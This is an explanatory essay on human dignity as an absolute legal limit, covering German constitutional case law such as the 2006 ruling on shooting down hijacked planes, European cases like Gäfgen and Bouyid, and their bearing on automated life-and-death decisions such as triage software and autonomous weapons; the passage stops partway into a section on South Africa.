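# Human dignity as a legal limit on automated decisions about life and death

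## What does it mean to call human dignity a legal limit?

In law, human dignity is the equal inherent worth of every person. Many constitutions and human rights treaties require the state to respect it. This requirement often serves as a reason for having rights at all or as a guide to interpreting them. Some courts, especially in Germany, go further and treat dignity as a limit the state may not cross for any purpose, even to save lives. That position is now relevant to software, because software is used in decisions about who lives and who dies, and programmers can easily make it compare numbers of lives or chances of survival.

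### Dignity in the legal texts

The *Universal Declaration of Human Rights*, which the United Nations General Assembly proclaimed in December 1948, treats dignity as a starting point. Its preamble describes recognition of everyone's inherent dignity and equal rights as the foundation of freedom, justice and peace. Article 1 declares all human beings "free and equal in dignity and rights". Neither passage gives anyone a separate claim to dignity that a court could enforce.

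Two treaties of 1966 turned much of the Declaration into binding obligations. The UN General Assembly's *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966) and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, adopted in the same resolution, share a preamble clause under which the rights "derive from the inherent dignity of the human person", so here too dignity is a foundation. The civil and political Covenant adds one narrow right in Article 10, which requires states to treat everyone in detention with humanity and with respect for their dignity. Neither treaty has a general dignity clause that people at liberty could rely on.

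The West German constitution had already gone further. Article 1 of the Parliamentary Council's *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* (1949) opens with the words "Human dignity shall be inviolable" and obliges all state authority to respect and protect dignity. Lawyers call the second obligation a duty to protect, which means the state must take active steps to guard people's rights against threats from others. In the next paragraph, the German people "therefore" acknowledge human rights, which makes dignity the basis for the whole catalogue of rights. The wording is less clear about whether dignity is itself a right, since the third paragraph makes "the following basic rights" binding and dignity comes before them. Barak (2015), in *Human dignity in German constitutional law*, nonetheless classes it as an absolute and eternal right and as the supreme value of the constitution.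 Its permanence has a basis in Article 79(3), which forbids constitutional amendments that affect the principles of Article 1.

Barak also rejects the official English translation of *unantastbar*, which means "untouchable", and considers "inviolable" wrong. The English version of the Basic Law also uses "inviolable" in Article 10, on private correspondence, and Article 13, on the home, where the German has a different adjective, *unverletzlich*. Both articles go on to permit restrictions such as surveillance and searches, so the English word cannot be used to show whether the state may limit dignity. The better textual evidence that it may not is the absence of a restriction clause after the dignity guarantee.

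The first article of the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights closely follows the German model. The official explanations, which the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) publishes with the article in *Article 1*, describe dignity as both a right in itself and the "real basis of fundamental rights". They add that dignity must be respected even where the law restricts another right. The explanations do not have the status of law, but they are an accepted aid to interpretation. Neagoe (2025), in *Human Dignity as a Principle of Interpretation of European Union Law*, finds that dignity is also a founding value in the Treaty on European Union and a general principle of EU law in the *Omega* case.

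South Africa's constitution also makes dignity both a founding value and a right. Section 10 of the *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, 1996* gives everyone inherent dignity and a right to have it respected and protected, while sections 1 and 7 name dignity among the values of the state. In *Dawood v Minister of Home Affairs* (2000), a case about foreigners married to South African residents, the Constitutional Court of South Africa held that section 10 creates a "justiciable and enforceable right". The court needed section 10 because no other clause protected family life. It observed that in many cases an affront to dignity will primarily breach a more specific right, such as equality or bodily integrity. The founding values can be amended, but according to the South African Department of Justice, a change to section 1 needs the support of at least 75 per cent of the National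 Assembly.

Some scholars think it is a mistake to treat dignity as both a foundational principle and a right. O'Mahony (2012), in *There is no such thing as a right to dignity*, argued that dignity would be a more workable tool if lawyers kept it as a principle. But even where dignity is clearly a right, there is still the question of whether the state may limit it.

### How a right ordinarily gives way

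Most rights can be restricted for a good enough reason. For example, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects freedom of movement but allows legal restrictions that are necessary for national security, public order, public health or the rights of others. Courts in many countries test such restrictions by balancing, also known as proportionality. Lex-Atlas: Covid-19's *final decisions on the federal emergency brake*, a commentary on two German pandemic rulings, traces this test through six decades of German case law and divides it into four steps.

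One of those rulings concerned a curfew that the German parliament imposed in April 2021. People had to stay home between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. wherever weekly new coronavirus infections stayed above 100 per 100,000 inhabitants for three days in a row. The law made exceptions for work, medical emergencies and similarly important reasons, and people could exercise outdoors alone until midnight. Many of those affected challenged the curfew in court.

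A measure must first have a legitimate purpose. Protecting life and health and keeping hospitals functioning easily qualify. Second, the measure must be suitable, meaning that it can contribute to its purpose. Experts disagreed about whether a night curfew did. In an interim decision, the Federal Constitutional Court found that the curfew was not obviously unsuitable and that parliament had room to make its own assessment. Third, the measure must be necessary, so it fails if a milder one would work as well. The judges saw no obvious, less intrusive way to enforce the existing limits on social contact as effectively.

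Only the fourth step, appropriateness, involves weighing in the strict sense. A measure can be useful and the mildest one available, yet still burden people too much for what it achieves. At the interim stage, the judges asked only whether the curfew was manifestly inappropriate and could not find that it was. In November, the Federal Constitutional Court rejected the complaints in its final ruling, *Federal pandemic emergency brake I (curfews and contact restrictions)* (2021). The headings of the part on a cap on private meetings show that the judges first assessed the weight of the interference, including the factors that aggravate or mitigate it, then the importance of the common good, and then the balance between them. They added a general warning that the state may consider extensive curfews only in situations of extreme danger.

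The same test could have had the opposite result if the virus had been less dangerous or the curfew had allowed no exceptions. A limitable right always carries weight and sometimes prevails, but some set of facts would justify restricting it.

South Africa's constitution contains a version of this test. Section 36 requires courts to consider, among other things, the nature of the right, the importance of the purpose, the extent of the limitation and whether less restrictive means exist. It applies to the whole Bill of Rights, so a law may limit even the right to dignity if the justification is strong enough. In the German constitution, by contrast, the Parliamentary Council allowed interference with the right to life "pursuant to a law" but gave no such permission for dignity. A killing by the state may therefore be lawful in Germany, and an objection based on dignity must rest on more than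 the fact that someone dies.

### Limits that nothing outweighs

The ban on torture is the familiar example of a limit without exceptions. Article 7 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights prohibits torture and cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. The Covenant lists purposes for which states may restrict freedom of movement and freedom of expression, but it lists none for Article 7.

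Article 7's ban on torture and cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment is a non-balanceable limit, meaning that no competing interest, however weighty, can justify crossing it. Suppose the police hold a man who knows where a bomb is hidden. If the ban were open to balancing, there might be a reasonable case for hurting him: the purpose is to save lives, pain might make him talk, nothing gentler has worked, and there are many potential victims and only one suspect. Under Article 7, a court considers only whether the treatment was torture, or cruel, inhuman or degrading. If it was, it violated the ban, regardless of how many people were in danger.

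A right that the state may never suspend can still be one that courts weigh, so it is not necessarily a legal limit in this sense. Human rights treaties often let governments derogate from some rights, that is, suspend them to the extent that a grave public emergency strictly requires. The UN General Assembly put both the torture ban and freedom of religion on a list of articles from which no derogation is possible, yet the law may restrict religious practice in ordinary times to protect public safety, health or the rights of others. Similarly, the table of non-derogable rights in South Africa's constitution protects dignity "Entirely" in an emergency, but section 36 allows it to be limited in ordinary times.

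When a legal limit is absolute, disputes turn to what it covers. A government that cannot justify torture will say that what its interrogators did was not torture, and judges must then decide what counts as torture. Deciding what violates dignity is harder because the word is so general. German judges ask whether the state has treated a person as a mere object, a test known as the object formula, and much depends on how they interpret that phrase. Critics suspect that in interpreting it, judges still weigh dignity against other interests, which an absolute limit is supposed to prevent. Courts also have a reason to define dignity narrowly, since whatever it protects overrides every other interest.

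The comparison with torture may also make dignity seem easier to treat as an absolute limit than it is. A state can always obey the ban on torture by not torturing anyone. But Article 1 of the Basic Law requires the state both to respect and to protect dignity, and in an emergency these duties can conflict, because a state that refuses to sacrifice one person may leave another to die. If both duties were absolute in the same way, the state would then break the law whatever it did. A defender of the doctrine therefore has to explain why the duty to respect comes first, or why the duty to protect requires less.

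### Degrees of automation

A decision is automated to the extent that software makes the choice. Suppose several patients are waiting for one intensive care bed. With the least automation, a program ranks the patients and a doctor assigns the bed. This is a decision-support system, in which the software recommends and a human formally decides. With more automation, the program assigns the bed unless a doctor objects within, say, five minutes. With the most, the program assigns the bed and no one has a chance to intervene.

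The boundaries are less clear in practice than on paper. Doctors who are busy, or who have learned to trust the ranking, may approve it without checking it, a tendency known as automation bias. Where the software acts unless stopped, an inattentive supervisor produces the same result as no supervisor. Even the highest degree of automation involves people, since somebody chose the rules or the training data beforehand, without knowing which patients would turn up.

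The degree of automation describes a particular task more than a whole machine. For example, a car may brake by itself while the passenger picks the destination.

Four settings raise the question of dignity most sharply:

- An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention, so what it settles is whom or what to attack.
- Triage settles who gets treatment first, or at all, when treatment cannot reach everyone.
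- A driverless car facing an unavoidable collision has to brake or steer in some direction, and the choice can determine who gets hurt.
- In policing, software may help to choose whom officers watch or stop, and an armed robot raises the question of whether to use force against a particular person.

### What a decision may count, and who may take it

People may object to machines making life-and-death decisions for either of two reasons. They may think the decisions are based on factors that should not be considered, such as a patient's age or the number of people on each side of a road. Or they may think a machine should not make these decisions at all, whatever factors it uses.

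Law has long contained rules of both types. Article 3 of the Basic Law forbids the state to disfavour anyone because of sex, race, faith or disability, among other grounds. This limits what a decision may take into account, whoever makes it. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, by contrast, limits who may decide, because it permits an execution only after a final judgement by a competent court. A minister who reached the same verdict on the same evidence could not order one. Article 13 of the Basic Law is stricter still about who decides, normally requiring an order from three judges to bug a suspect's home. These rules about who decides divide power among human officials and do not mention machines.

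The two types of limit call for different remedies. If a triage program is wrong because it considers age, its designers can remove age from the criteria, and a doctor who ranked patients by age by hand would be equally at fault. If it is wrong to leave the choice to a program at all, neither changing the criteria nor proving that the program makes fewer mistakes than doctors will fix the problem. The law would then require a person with real influence over the outcome. A decision can also satisfy one limit and violate the other. For example, a commander who personally selects victims by their religion satisfies any rule that a human must decide but violates the rule about which criteria are allowed.

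The dignity clauses do not mention criteria or machines. Anyone who derives a limit on automated decisions from them has to say which type of limit it is and argue for it, because a ban on weighing lives and a requirement that a human decide do not imply each other.

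## How did German judges make dignity a limit that cannot be weighed?

The Basic Law does not define dignity, so the Federal Constitutional Court needed a test for violations before it could enforce Article 1 as an absolute limit. It adopted the object formula from legal scholarship and narrowed it in a series of cases. In 2006 the court applied the narrowed test and struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down hijacked passenger planes, even though the law's purpose was to save lives.

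### From Kant to a legal commentary

The formula goes back to a rule that Immanuel Kant set out in 1785 in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*. According to *Prohibition of instrumentalization*, a short entry by the German bioethics centre DRZE, the rule forbids complete instrumentalisation, which means using a person solely for purposes that are not her own, without respecting her as an end in herself. People may still use each other in ordinary ways. A passenger uses a taxi driver to get home, but the driver has agreed to the trip and earns a living from it.

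German lawyers, not Kant, tied dignity closely to this rule. Von der Pfordten (2009), in *On the Dignity of Man in Kant*, finds that the *Groundwork* does not attach dignity to the formula about means and ends, and that the *Doctrine of Right* (1797), Kant's main work on law, contains no significant treatment of dignity. A judge therefore cannot find out what the legal test requires just by reading Kant more closely.

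The lawyer mainly responsible was Günter Dürig, who wrote the section on Article 1 in a leading commentary on the Basic Law. *The Protection of Human Dignity (Article 1 of the Basic Law)* (Benda, 2000) dates that section to 1959 and remarks that nobody had updated it in the forty years since. Dürig thought it easiest to define dignity by describing its violation. He wrote that a violation occurs when someone degrades an actual human being to an object, a mere means or a replaceable quantity (quoted in Vilmar, 1969, *Ist unsere Betriebs- und Arbeitsordnung verfassungswidrig?*). The word for "replaceable", *vertretbar*, is also the German legal term for fungible goods such as grain, which are traded by number or weight. Dürig added that the technical jargon of the time showed what was at stake, since it described people as things that can be registered, replaced or shot down.

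Taken literally, the formula covers far too much. Vilmar, writing about factory work, concluded that dignity suffers wherever a person only takes orders and serves as an instrument of someone else's will. In 1957 a contributor to a law journal argued that having to obey traffic lights violates dignity, because a soulless automatic machine then regulates human conduct. Benda, a former president of the Constitutional Court, lists this among the "petty claims" based on Article 1. By 2000 the Court had received more than 100,000 constitutional complaints. Many alleged a breach of dignity, but the judges agreed in only a very few cases.

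### How the Court narrowed the formula

The wiretapping judgment of 15 December 1970 introduced an important qualification. Parliament had amended Article 10 of the Basic Law to allow secret monitoring of post and telephone calls. The accompanying statute, which the European Court of Human Rights later considered in *Klass and Others v. Germany*, did not always require the authorities to tell people they had been monitored, and it gave them no way to challenge the surveillance in court. Because parliament had changed the constitution itself, the challengers had to show that the amendment affected one of the principles that Article 79(3) puts beyond amendment. Dürig submitted an expert opinion in the proceedings. The Federal Constitutional Court (1970) upheld the amendment by five votes to three.

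Later judgments have kept the majority's reading of the object formula. In 2004, for example, the Court repeated that the ban on treating people as objects "has its limits" (translation published by the University of Texas School of Law). A suspect is the object of a criminal investigation, but that alone does not violate the suspect's dignity. Treatment violates dignity only if it also calls into question, as a matter of principle, the person's status as a subject, meaning someone with a will and rights of her own. Whether it does depends on the circumstances of the case.

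The three dissenting judges, Geller, von Schlabrendorff and Rupp (1970), would have declared the amendment void. The majority had read a duty of later notice into it, but the dissenters thought its wording too clear for that. *Zum Menschenwuerdesatz des Grundgesetzes* (2017) includes a passage in which they refused to reduce the unamendable core of the constitution to a ban on torture, the pillory and the methods of the Third Reich. They thought the state already violated that core if it summarily disposed of a person by official order. Since 1970, disputes about dignity have largely been about what counts as denying that someone is a subject. Durner's *Staatsrecht II*, a set of lecture slides from Bonn, still teaches the object formula in this qualified form.

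The next major case concerned life imprisonment. A trial court in Verden had found that a drug-dealing Berlin police officer shot a customer who was threatening to report him. The criminal code prescribed a life sentence, but the trial court considered this unconstitutional and referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court. That court's *Headnotes to the Judgment of the First Senate of 21 June 1977* (1977) state that the sentence is lawful as long as the prisoner keeps a real chance of release.

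The judges reasoned that the Basic Law protects the freedom of people who live in a community. Citing the wiretapping case, they held that individuals must accept reasonable restrictions for the sake of living together. But the state may not turn an offender into a mere object in the fight against crime. Imprisoning people without any hope of freedom, however much they might change, would violate their dignity. The possibility of a pardon was not enough, because officials granted pardons at their own discretion. Parliament therefore had to set the conditions for release by statute. The resulting parole rule took effect in May 1982, and the Federal Constitutional Court later confirmed that the 1977 judgment had shaped it.

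Experts at the 1977 hearing disagreed about whether decades in prison destroy a prisoner's personality. The judges did not settle this question and relied partly on how life sentences worked in practice. State governments had pardoned 702 life prisoners by the end of 1975, and prisoners served about 20 years on average. The judges added that any assessment of what dignity requires is based on current knowledge and "is not valid indefinitely". What dignity requires can therefore change as evidence accumulates, even though nothing can outweigh it.

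Under the judgment, the state can also keep a prisoner who remains dangerous in prison to protect the public without violating dignity. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnote to the Order of the Second Senate of 8 November 2006* (2006) confirmed this even for prisoners who have served the time their guilt requires. Courts must apply proportionality strictly when they decide on release, so that the chance of freedom remains realistic. Dignity thus sets a minimum that the state must respect, and judges balance competing interests above it.

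The Federal Constitutional Court most explicitly excluded balancing in 2004, in a case about hidden microphones in suspects' homes. Its *Leitsätze zum Urteil des Ersten Senats vom 3. März 2004* (2004) recognise a core of private life that dignity protects absolutely. The police may not listen in on this core to investigate a crime, and courts do not weigh it against the interest in prosecution. If officers record such material anyway, they must delete it and may not use it. Respecting the limit in that case meant losing evidence, while in a case two years later it could have meant losing thousands of lives.

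### The law on hijacked aircraft

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, a smaller incident in Germany added to the pressure for new legislation. In January 2003 an armed man in a hijacked light aircraft circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. The authorities evacuated the city centre. The man, who turned out to be confused and acting alone, landed after the authorities met his demands.

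The Aviation Security Act of January 2005 allowed fighter jets to divert such a plane, force it to land or fire warning shots. If these measures failed, section 14(3) allowed the armed forces to shoot the plane down, but only if someone evidently intended to use it to kill people and there was no other way to avert the danger. Only the defence minister or the minister's deputy could give the order. Four lawyers, a patent attorney and a flight captain challenged the provision, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006). They had standing because they flew often and could not reasonably be expected to wait until the state shot down a plane they were on.

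The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* declared section 14(3) void for two separate reasons, one about federal powers and the other about human dignity. The Basic Law lets the armed forces help the German states after disasters and grave accidents, but the judges held that this help could not include military weapons. That reason alone was enough to void the section. Lepsius, in *Human Dignity and the Downing of Aircraft*, a commentary on the judgment, points out that parliament could have removed this obstacle by amending the constitution. Parliament cannot amend away the protection of dignity in Article 1, so the second reason mattered far more.

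The dignity argument begins with the right to life, which Parliament may limit by statute. A statute that allows a plane to be shot down is therefore not unconstitutional merely because almost everyone on board would die. But it must comply with the rest of the constitution, including Article 1, and the judges called human life the "vital basis" of dignity. They therefore had to decide whether the killing treats a person as a mere object.

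The judges concluded that shooting down a hijacked plane treats its passengers and crew as objects. The hijackers have already taken away their control over their own lives, and the state makes them objects a second time by using their deaths as a means of saving others. They cannot escape or influence what happens, and they have done nothing to cause the danger. By deciding unilaterally whether they will live, the state denies them the value that every person has for her own sake. The judges reached this conclusion without comparing the number of people on board with the number on the ground. Scholars have since disputed several steps of the argument, including the claim that the state uses the passengers' deaths as a means.

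Lepsius noticed a change in how the Court used Article 1. In its first abortion judgment, in 1975, the Court had combined dignity with the right to life, so that almost any taking of life seemed to raise an issue of dignity. On Lepsius's reading, the 2006 judgment quietly abandoned this connection and returned to the older object formula, under which the problem is how the state treats people, not simply that they die. This reading overstates the break, since the judges still described life and dignity as closely linked, but it helps explain why the same judgment could allow the state to kill the hijackers.

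### Why the attackers are different

If only attackers are on board, the state may in principle shoot the plane down. They also have dignity and will also die so that others can live, but they have unlawfully attacked other people and can stop at any time. In the judges' view, holding them responsible for the consequences of their own choices respects them as subjects rather than making them mere objects of a rescue operation.

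With dignity out of the way, the ordinary test of proportionality applied, and the provision passed each step:

- Saving lives is important enough to justify even a grave interference with the right to life.
- Shooting the plane down is suitable, because there may be cases in which it works without killing people on the ground.
- It is necessary, because no milder measure is equally effective. The Act already provided for airport searches and other precautions, but these cannot prevent every attack.
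- It is appropriate, because the attackers created the danger and could avert their own deaths by giving up their plan, whereas the people in the target area usually cannot get out of the way.

This part of the judgment shows that German constitutional law does not forbid all weighing of lives. The judges weighed the attackers' lives against those of their intended victims and found that responsibility for the attack reduced the weight of the interference. But they ruled out making this calculation with people who had no part in causing the danger.

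### Five counterarguments

Supporters of the law had offered several reasons why killing the passengers might not violate their dignity. The first was that anyone who boards a plane knows about the risk of hijacking and implicitly agrees that the state may shoot the plane down. The judges dismissed this presumed consent as a fiction with no realistic basis. Because they rejected the factual premise, they did not have to consider what would follow if a passenger really had consented.

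A more serious objection is that the passengers will die anyway. If the plane is about to hit a building, shooting it down shortens their lives by only a few minutes and may save everyone in the building. The judges replied that the constitution gives a person's life and dignity the same protection however long that person has left to live. They added that predictions of the passengers' deaths will usually be unreliable, since there may still be a chance of rescue, but their first reply does not depend on this.

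Some had also argued that the people on board have become part of the weapon and must accept being treated as such. The judges found this view a plain example of the attitude that Article 1 forbids. On this view, human beings are parts of a thing, so the state may destroy them along with the rest of it.

The judges were more cautious about the argument that individuals have a duty to the community to give up their lives if this is the only way to save the legal order from destruction. They did not decide whether such a duty exists, but held that it could not justify section 14(3), because the provision dealt with accidents and crimes, including those of mentally unstable people, and not with attempts to abolish the state. Even a politically motivated hijacking does not normally threaten the state's existence.

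The final argument is the strongest because it comes from Article 1 itself. The state also has a duty to protect the people on the ground, who may die if it does nothing. In October 1977, the Court recognised that the state must protect every human life, but it rejected the application made on behalf of the kidnapped industrialist Hanns Martin Schleyer (Federal Constitutional Court, 1977).

In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court cited that decision to show that the authorities are usually free to choose how to fulfil the duty to protect. That choice may narrow to a single means if no other would be effective. But the court held that the state may use only means that the constitution permits. It may not shoot down the passengers' plane, because the passengers also have a claim to protection and the state would be killing them instead.

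The Court avoids a conflict between two absolute duties by limiting what the duty to protect requires. The state can always meet its duty to respect dignity by refraining from the acts that duty forbids. Its duty to protect requires only what it can lawfully do, even if that is not enough. Suppose a plane with 100 passengers is heading for a stadium with 50,000 spectators. The state must warn the spectators, try to divert the plane and take any other step that might help, except killing the passengers. The result would be the same with ten passengers, because the argument does not depend on the numbers. In Lepsius's words, the Court denied parliament "the right to make tragic choices".

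Lepsius also predicted that duties to protect were disappearing from German constitutional law, because the judges had made so little use of them in a case so well suited to them. That prediction was wrong, since the Court relied on a duty to protect in its 2021 order on triage. The 2006 judgment limited what the duty could justify but did not abolish it.

### Uncertainty is a separate argument

Besides the argument about objectification, the judgment makes one about how uncertain the facts would be. The pilots' association Vereinigung Cockpit told the Court that it may be unclear whether a serious incident is even under way. Interceptors can get only so close to a suspicious plane, and their pilots gain only vague information even in ideal weather. The hijackers' aims usually remain speculation until the end. A cabin crew organisation added that messages have to pass from the cabin to the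 cockpit and then to the ground, with errors possible at each stage, and that the situation on board can change in seconds. The minister would have to act on suspicion and might give the order too early.

Lepsius treats this as an implicit proportionality test and thinks it did much to persuade the judges. A law that kills everyone on board for certain, to prevent something that might not happen, is hard to defend even if balancing is allowed. Lepsius also notes that planes quite often lose radio contact for harmless reasons, so acting on uncertain information could lead to fatal mistakes.

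Technology affects the arguments from dignity and uncertainty differently, so they need to be kept separate. The judges wrote that the deliberate killing of innocent people in this situation is inconceivable under Article 1, "especially when such uncertainties exist". The word "especially" suggests that uncertainty makes the violation worse but is not necessary for it. The official headnote on dignity does not mention uncertainty.

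If a system could establish beyond doubt what the hijackers intended, where the plane would hit and that nobody on board could be rescued, the factual argument would disappear, along with the second reply to the claim that the passengers are doomed. But the objection that the state uses innocent people's deaths to save others would remain. More accurate sensors and predictions cannot make this kind of killing lawful, because they address only an argument that the judges offered in addition to this objection.

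Better information could still change the outcome in another way, by showing who is on board. If it proved that a plane carried only attackers, or nobody, the absolute limit would not apply. The judges also tolerated more uncertainty in such cases. Suspected attackers who mean no harm can respond to a warning shot by turning away or landing, so the judges held them responsible for any remaining doubt. Passengers have no similar way to show that the order to shoot is a mistake.

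### What the judgment left open

The judges decided only what parliament may authorise in advance. They expressly left open how criminal law should treat a minister who ordered the shooting anyway, or a pilot who carried out the order. Neither could rely on a statute that made the killing lawful, but a criminal court would not necessarily have to convict them.

The ruling also applies only outside a state of war. Section 14(3) dealt with what the judges called a non-military aviation incident, in which the armed forces were supporting the police. The judges did not decide whether dignity imposes the same limit when soldiers attack a military target and expect civilians to die. They also left open whether there is a duty of sacrifice when an attack aims to destroy the constitutional order itself, and therefore what the state may do against such an attack.

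Even a plane carrying only attackers can kill people on the ground when its debris falls. According to statements made to the Court, the armed forces should not shoot if debris is certain to harm people in a densely populated area. The judges held that the danger to bystanders does not invalidate the power to shoot but must be considered in each decision to use it. The judgment therefore absolutely forbids knowingly killing passengers, but treats a risk to people under the flight path as one consideration among others. It does not explain how likely a bystander's death must be before the absolute limit applies to it as well.

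### What changed in 2012 and 2013

The governments of Bavaria and Hesse had also challenged the Act, and their case went to the Court's other chamber, the Second Senate. It wanted to depart from the 2006 judgment on three constitutional questions, so all the judges had to decide these together. Their plenary order of July 2012 dealt with federal powers and the use of the armed forces. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Application for judicial review submitted by Bavaria and Hesse* (2013) summarises both that order and the Second Senate's final decision of March 2013.

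The plenary reversed the earlier position on military weapons. The armed forces may use them inside Germany in exceptional situations to prevent a catastrophe, even a deliberate one, and need not wait until the damage is done. The plenary also found that the federal parliament could legislate on the matter under its power over air transport. Fighter jets may therefore force a hijacked plane to land, threaten it or fire warning shots. But if an emergency affects more than one German state, the whole federal government must decide whether to deploy them, however little time there is. The Second Senate therefore struck down the rule that let the defence minister decide alone in urgent cases.

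Neither decision reopened the question of dignity. Section 14(3) had been void since 2006, so the Second Senate discontinued that part of the proceedings as moot. For planes without innocent people on board, the 2006 judgment had struck the provision down only because the federation lacked the power to enact it. The plenary has since removed most of that obstacle, so parliament may now be able to pass a narrower law for planes that carry only attackers, although the Court has not ruled on one.

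Article 35 of the Basic Law, which governs disaster relief, requires the cabinet to make the decision. The dignity argument limits which considerations may count in that decision, so it would bind a unanimous cabinet as much as a single minister.

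## Do courts in other countries treat dignity the same way?

They mostly do not. Judges in many countries write about human dignity, but few treat it as something the state may never infringe. The key difference is whether a government that has interfered with someone's dignity can still win the case by giving a good enough reason, and a court that praises dignity highly may still allow this.

### Ill-treatment under the European Convention

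The European Court of Human Rights comes close to the German position only on ill-treatment. It enforces the European Convention on Human Rights, whose Article 3 bans torture and inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment.

The European Court of Human Rights' best-known case on saving a life by forbidden means is *Case of Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010). In September 2002, a law student in Frankfurt, Magnus Gäfgen, suffocated an 11-year-old boy and then demanded a ransom of one million euros from the boy's parents. According to the judgment, the police watched Gäfgen collect the money and arrested him, but he led them to believe that other kidnappers were holding the boy. The next morning the deputy chief of police, Daschner, ordered an officer to threaten Gäfgen with severe pain and, if necessary, to have it inflicted under medical supervision. Daschner's heads of department had repeatedly opposed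 this and wanted to confront Gäfgen with the boy's family instead. About ten minutes after the threat, Gäfgen revealed where he had hidden the body.

Daschner wrote in the police file that the threat's only purpose was to save the boy's life. A Frankfurt court believed this and still convicted both officers. It rejected their defence of necessity because the threat violated human dignity, whose protection allows no exceptions or balancing. The court considered their motive only in sentencing. It gave both a caution and a suspended fine, 10,800 euros for Daschner and 3,600 euros for the other officer.

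Gäfgen, who was serving a life sentence for murder, took his own case to Strasbourg. The Grand Chamber, a panel of 17 judges, accepted that the officers had tried to save a child. It classified the threat as inhuman treatment, which is less grave than torture, but Article 3 bans both absolutely. The judges held that the article leaves no room for "exceptions or justifying factors or balancing of interests". They also thought the officers' fines were too light for a breach of such a basic right.

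Germany pointed out that the Convention obliges states to protect life. The judges agreed but said this duty does not require a state to use methods that Article 3 forbids. The German judges had given the same answer in the 2006 aviation security case.

One objection to this solution is that the boy, if he had been alive, would probably have been suffering worse treatment than the police were threatening to inflict on Gäfgen. The legal scholar Greer, quoted in a Strasbourg Observers blog post (2020), called the reasoning "legal fetishism" that can lead to real injustice. A defender can reply that a state is responsible for its own officers' acts in a way that it is not responsible for a kidnapper's. That reply depends on a moral difference between harming someone and failing to rescue someone, which the judges assumed more than they argued for. The judgment has nevertheless been influential.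 A search done for the blog post found up to 183 later judgments that cite it on Article 3, including ten by the Grand Chamber.

An absolute ban also leaves open what should happen after a breach. Gäfgen's trial court excluded everything he had told investigators before the trial, but it openly weighed the threat against the seriousness of the murder and admitted the boy's body and the autopsy as evidence. The Grand Chamber in Strasbourg refused to weigh anything against Article 3 itself. But it held that the right to a fair trial is not absolute, and that this trial was fair because the conviction rested on a new confession Gäfgen made in court.

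Dignity played its largest role in a later case about much milder violence. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Bouyid v. Belgium* (2015) concerned two brothers who lived next to a Brussels police station. In December 2003 an officer slapped the younger brother, aged 17, who had refused to show his identity card and was protesting about his arrest. Two months later another officer slapped the elder brother during questioning, after telling him not to lean on the desk. Both officers denied it, but doctors had recorded marks on the brothers' faces within hours.

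Seven judges at first found no violation, reasoning that even if the slaps had happened, an isolated slap by an exasperated officer was not severe enough to count as degrading. The Grand Chamber disagreed by fourteen votes to three. It noted that the main text of the Convention does not mention dignity, but held that respect for dignity belongs to the Convention's "very essence". It ruled that when police use physical force that a person's own conduct has not made strictly necessary, they diminish that person's dignity and violate Article 3, however slight the effect. The judges cited a 1978 case in which the court had condemned a judicial birching because it treated the offender "as an object in the power of the authorities", wording that clearly resembles the German object formula.

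Under the "strictly necessary" test, whether force is allowed depends on what the person did, not on what the force might achieve. The test therefore differs from balancing, though it may resemble it. Officers may restrain a person who attacks them, but they cannot defend a slap by showing that it made a suspect cooperate.

The three dissenting judges called the slaps unacceptable and thought such acts should be crimes under national law, but did not consider them degrading treatment. A commentary from the University of Birmingham connects the dispute to a common assumption that an absolute wrong must also be rare. The majority was right to separate the two, since a rule without exceptions can still cover everyday acts. It is also easier to be strict about slaps, because a ban on slapping suspects rarely leads to anyone's death.

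Neither *Gäfgen* nor *Bouyid* concerned a killing. The European Convention on Human Rights deals with killing in a separate article on the right to life, which permits lethal force when it is absolutely necessary, for instance to defend someone against violence. If a state shot down a hijacked airliner, Strasbourg judges would probably begin with that test, but the two cases do not settle how the judges would apply it to the passengers.

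### Dignity as a reason for a ban

The main early case on dignity at the European Union's Court of Justice in Luxembourg was about a laser game. *Introduction to EU Law*, a set of teaching materials by Trüe, reproduces the judgment. In 1994 a company called Omega opened a "laserdrome" in Bonn, where players used laser devices shaped like sub-machine guns to hit sensors, some of them on other players' jackets. The city's police authority prohibited games in which people fired at human targets and so were "playing at killing". Each game that breached the order could cost Omega 10,000 marks. Omega got its equipment from a British company and argued that the ban restricted the freedom to provide services between member states.

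Germany's Federal Administrative Court thought the ban was correct under German law. In its view, the game offended dignity because it could awaken or strengthen in players an attitude denying that every person deserves recognition and respect. It did not claim that the players degraded each other. It also thought nobody could waive dignity for entertainment. The court suggested to the European Court of Justice that dignity was so important that there was no need to examine whether the ban was proportionate.

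The Court of Justice accepted the protection of dignity as a legitimate aim, then asked whether the ban was necessary and whether a less restrictive measure would have been enough. It upheld the ban as proportionate because the order prohibited only the version of the game with human targets. Germany did not have to show that other member states shared its view of dignity. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the game was unrestricted in the United Kingdom. According to the court's press release, *Community law does not preclude the prohibition imposed in Germany* (2004), the "affront to human dignity" justified restricting the freedom to provide services.

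In *Omega*, Bonn had restricted a business to protect dignity, so the judges weighed the company's commercial freedom and did not have to decide whether dignity itself can ever be outweighed. The judgment therefore does not endorse the German doctrine, although it is easily read that way. It allows a member state to keep a demanding idea of dignity without imposing it on the others. The official explanations of the Charter of Fundamental Rights better support an absolute limit in EU law.

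### Courts that weigh dignity

South Africa's Constitutional Court has given dignity great weight without treating it as absolute. In June 1995, in *S v Makwanyane*, it abolished the death penalty for murder. An appeal court had postponed the rest of two condemned men's appeal until the new Constitutional Court decided whether the penalty was constitutional. The decision was unanimous, and every judge wrote a separate opinion, according to the Death Penalty Information Center (2025).

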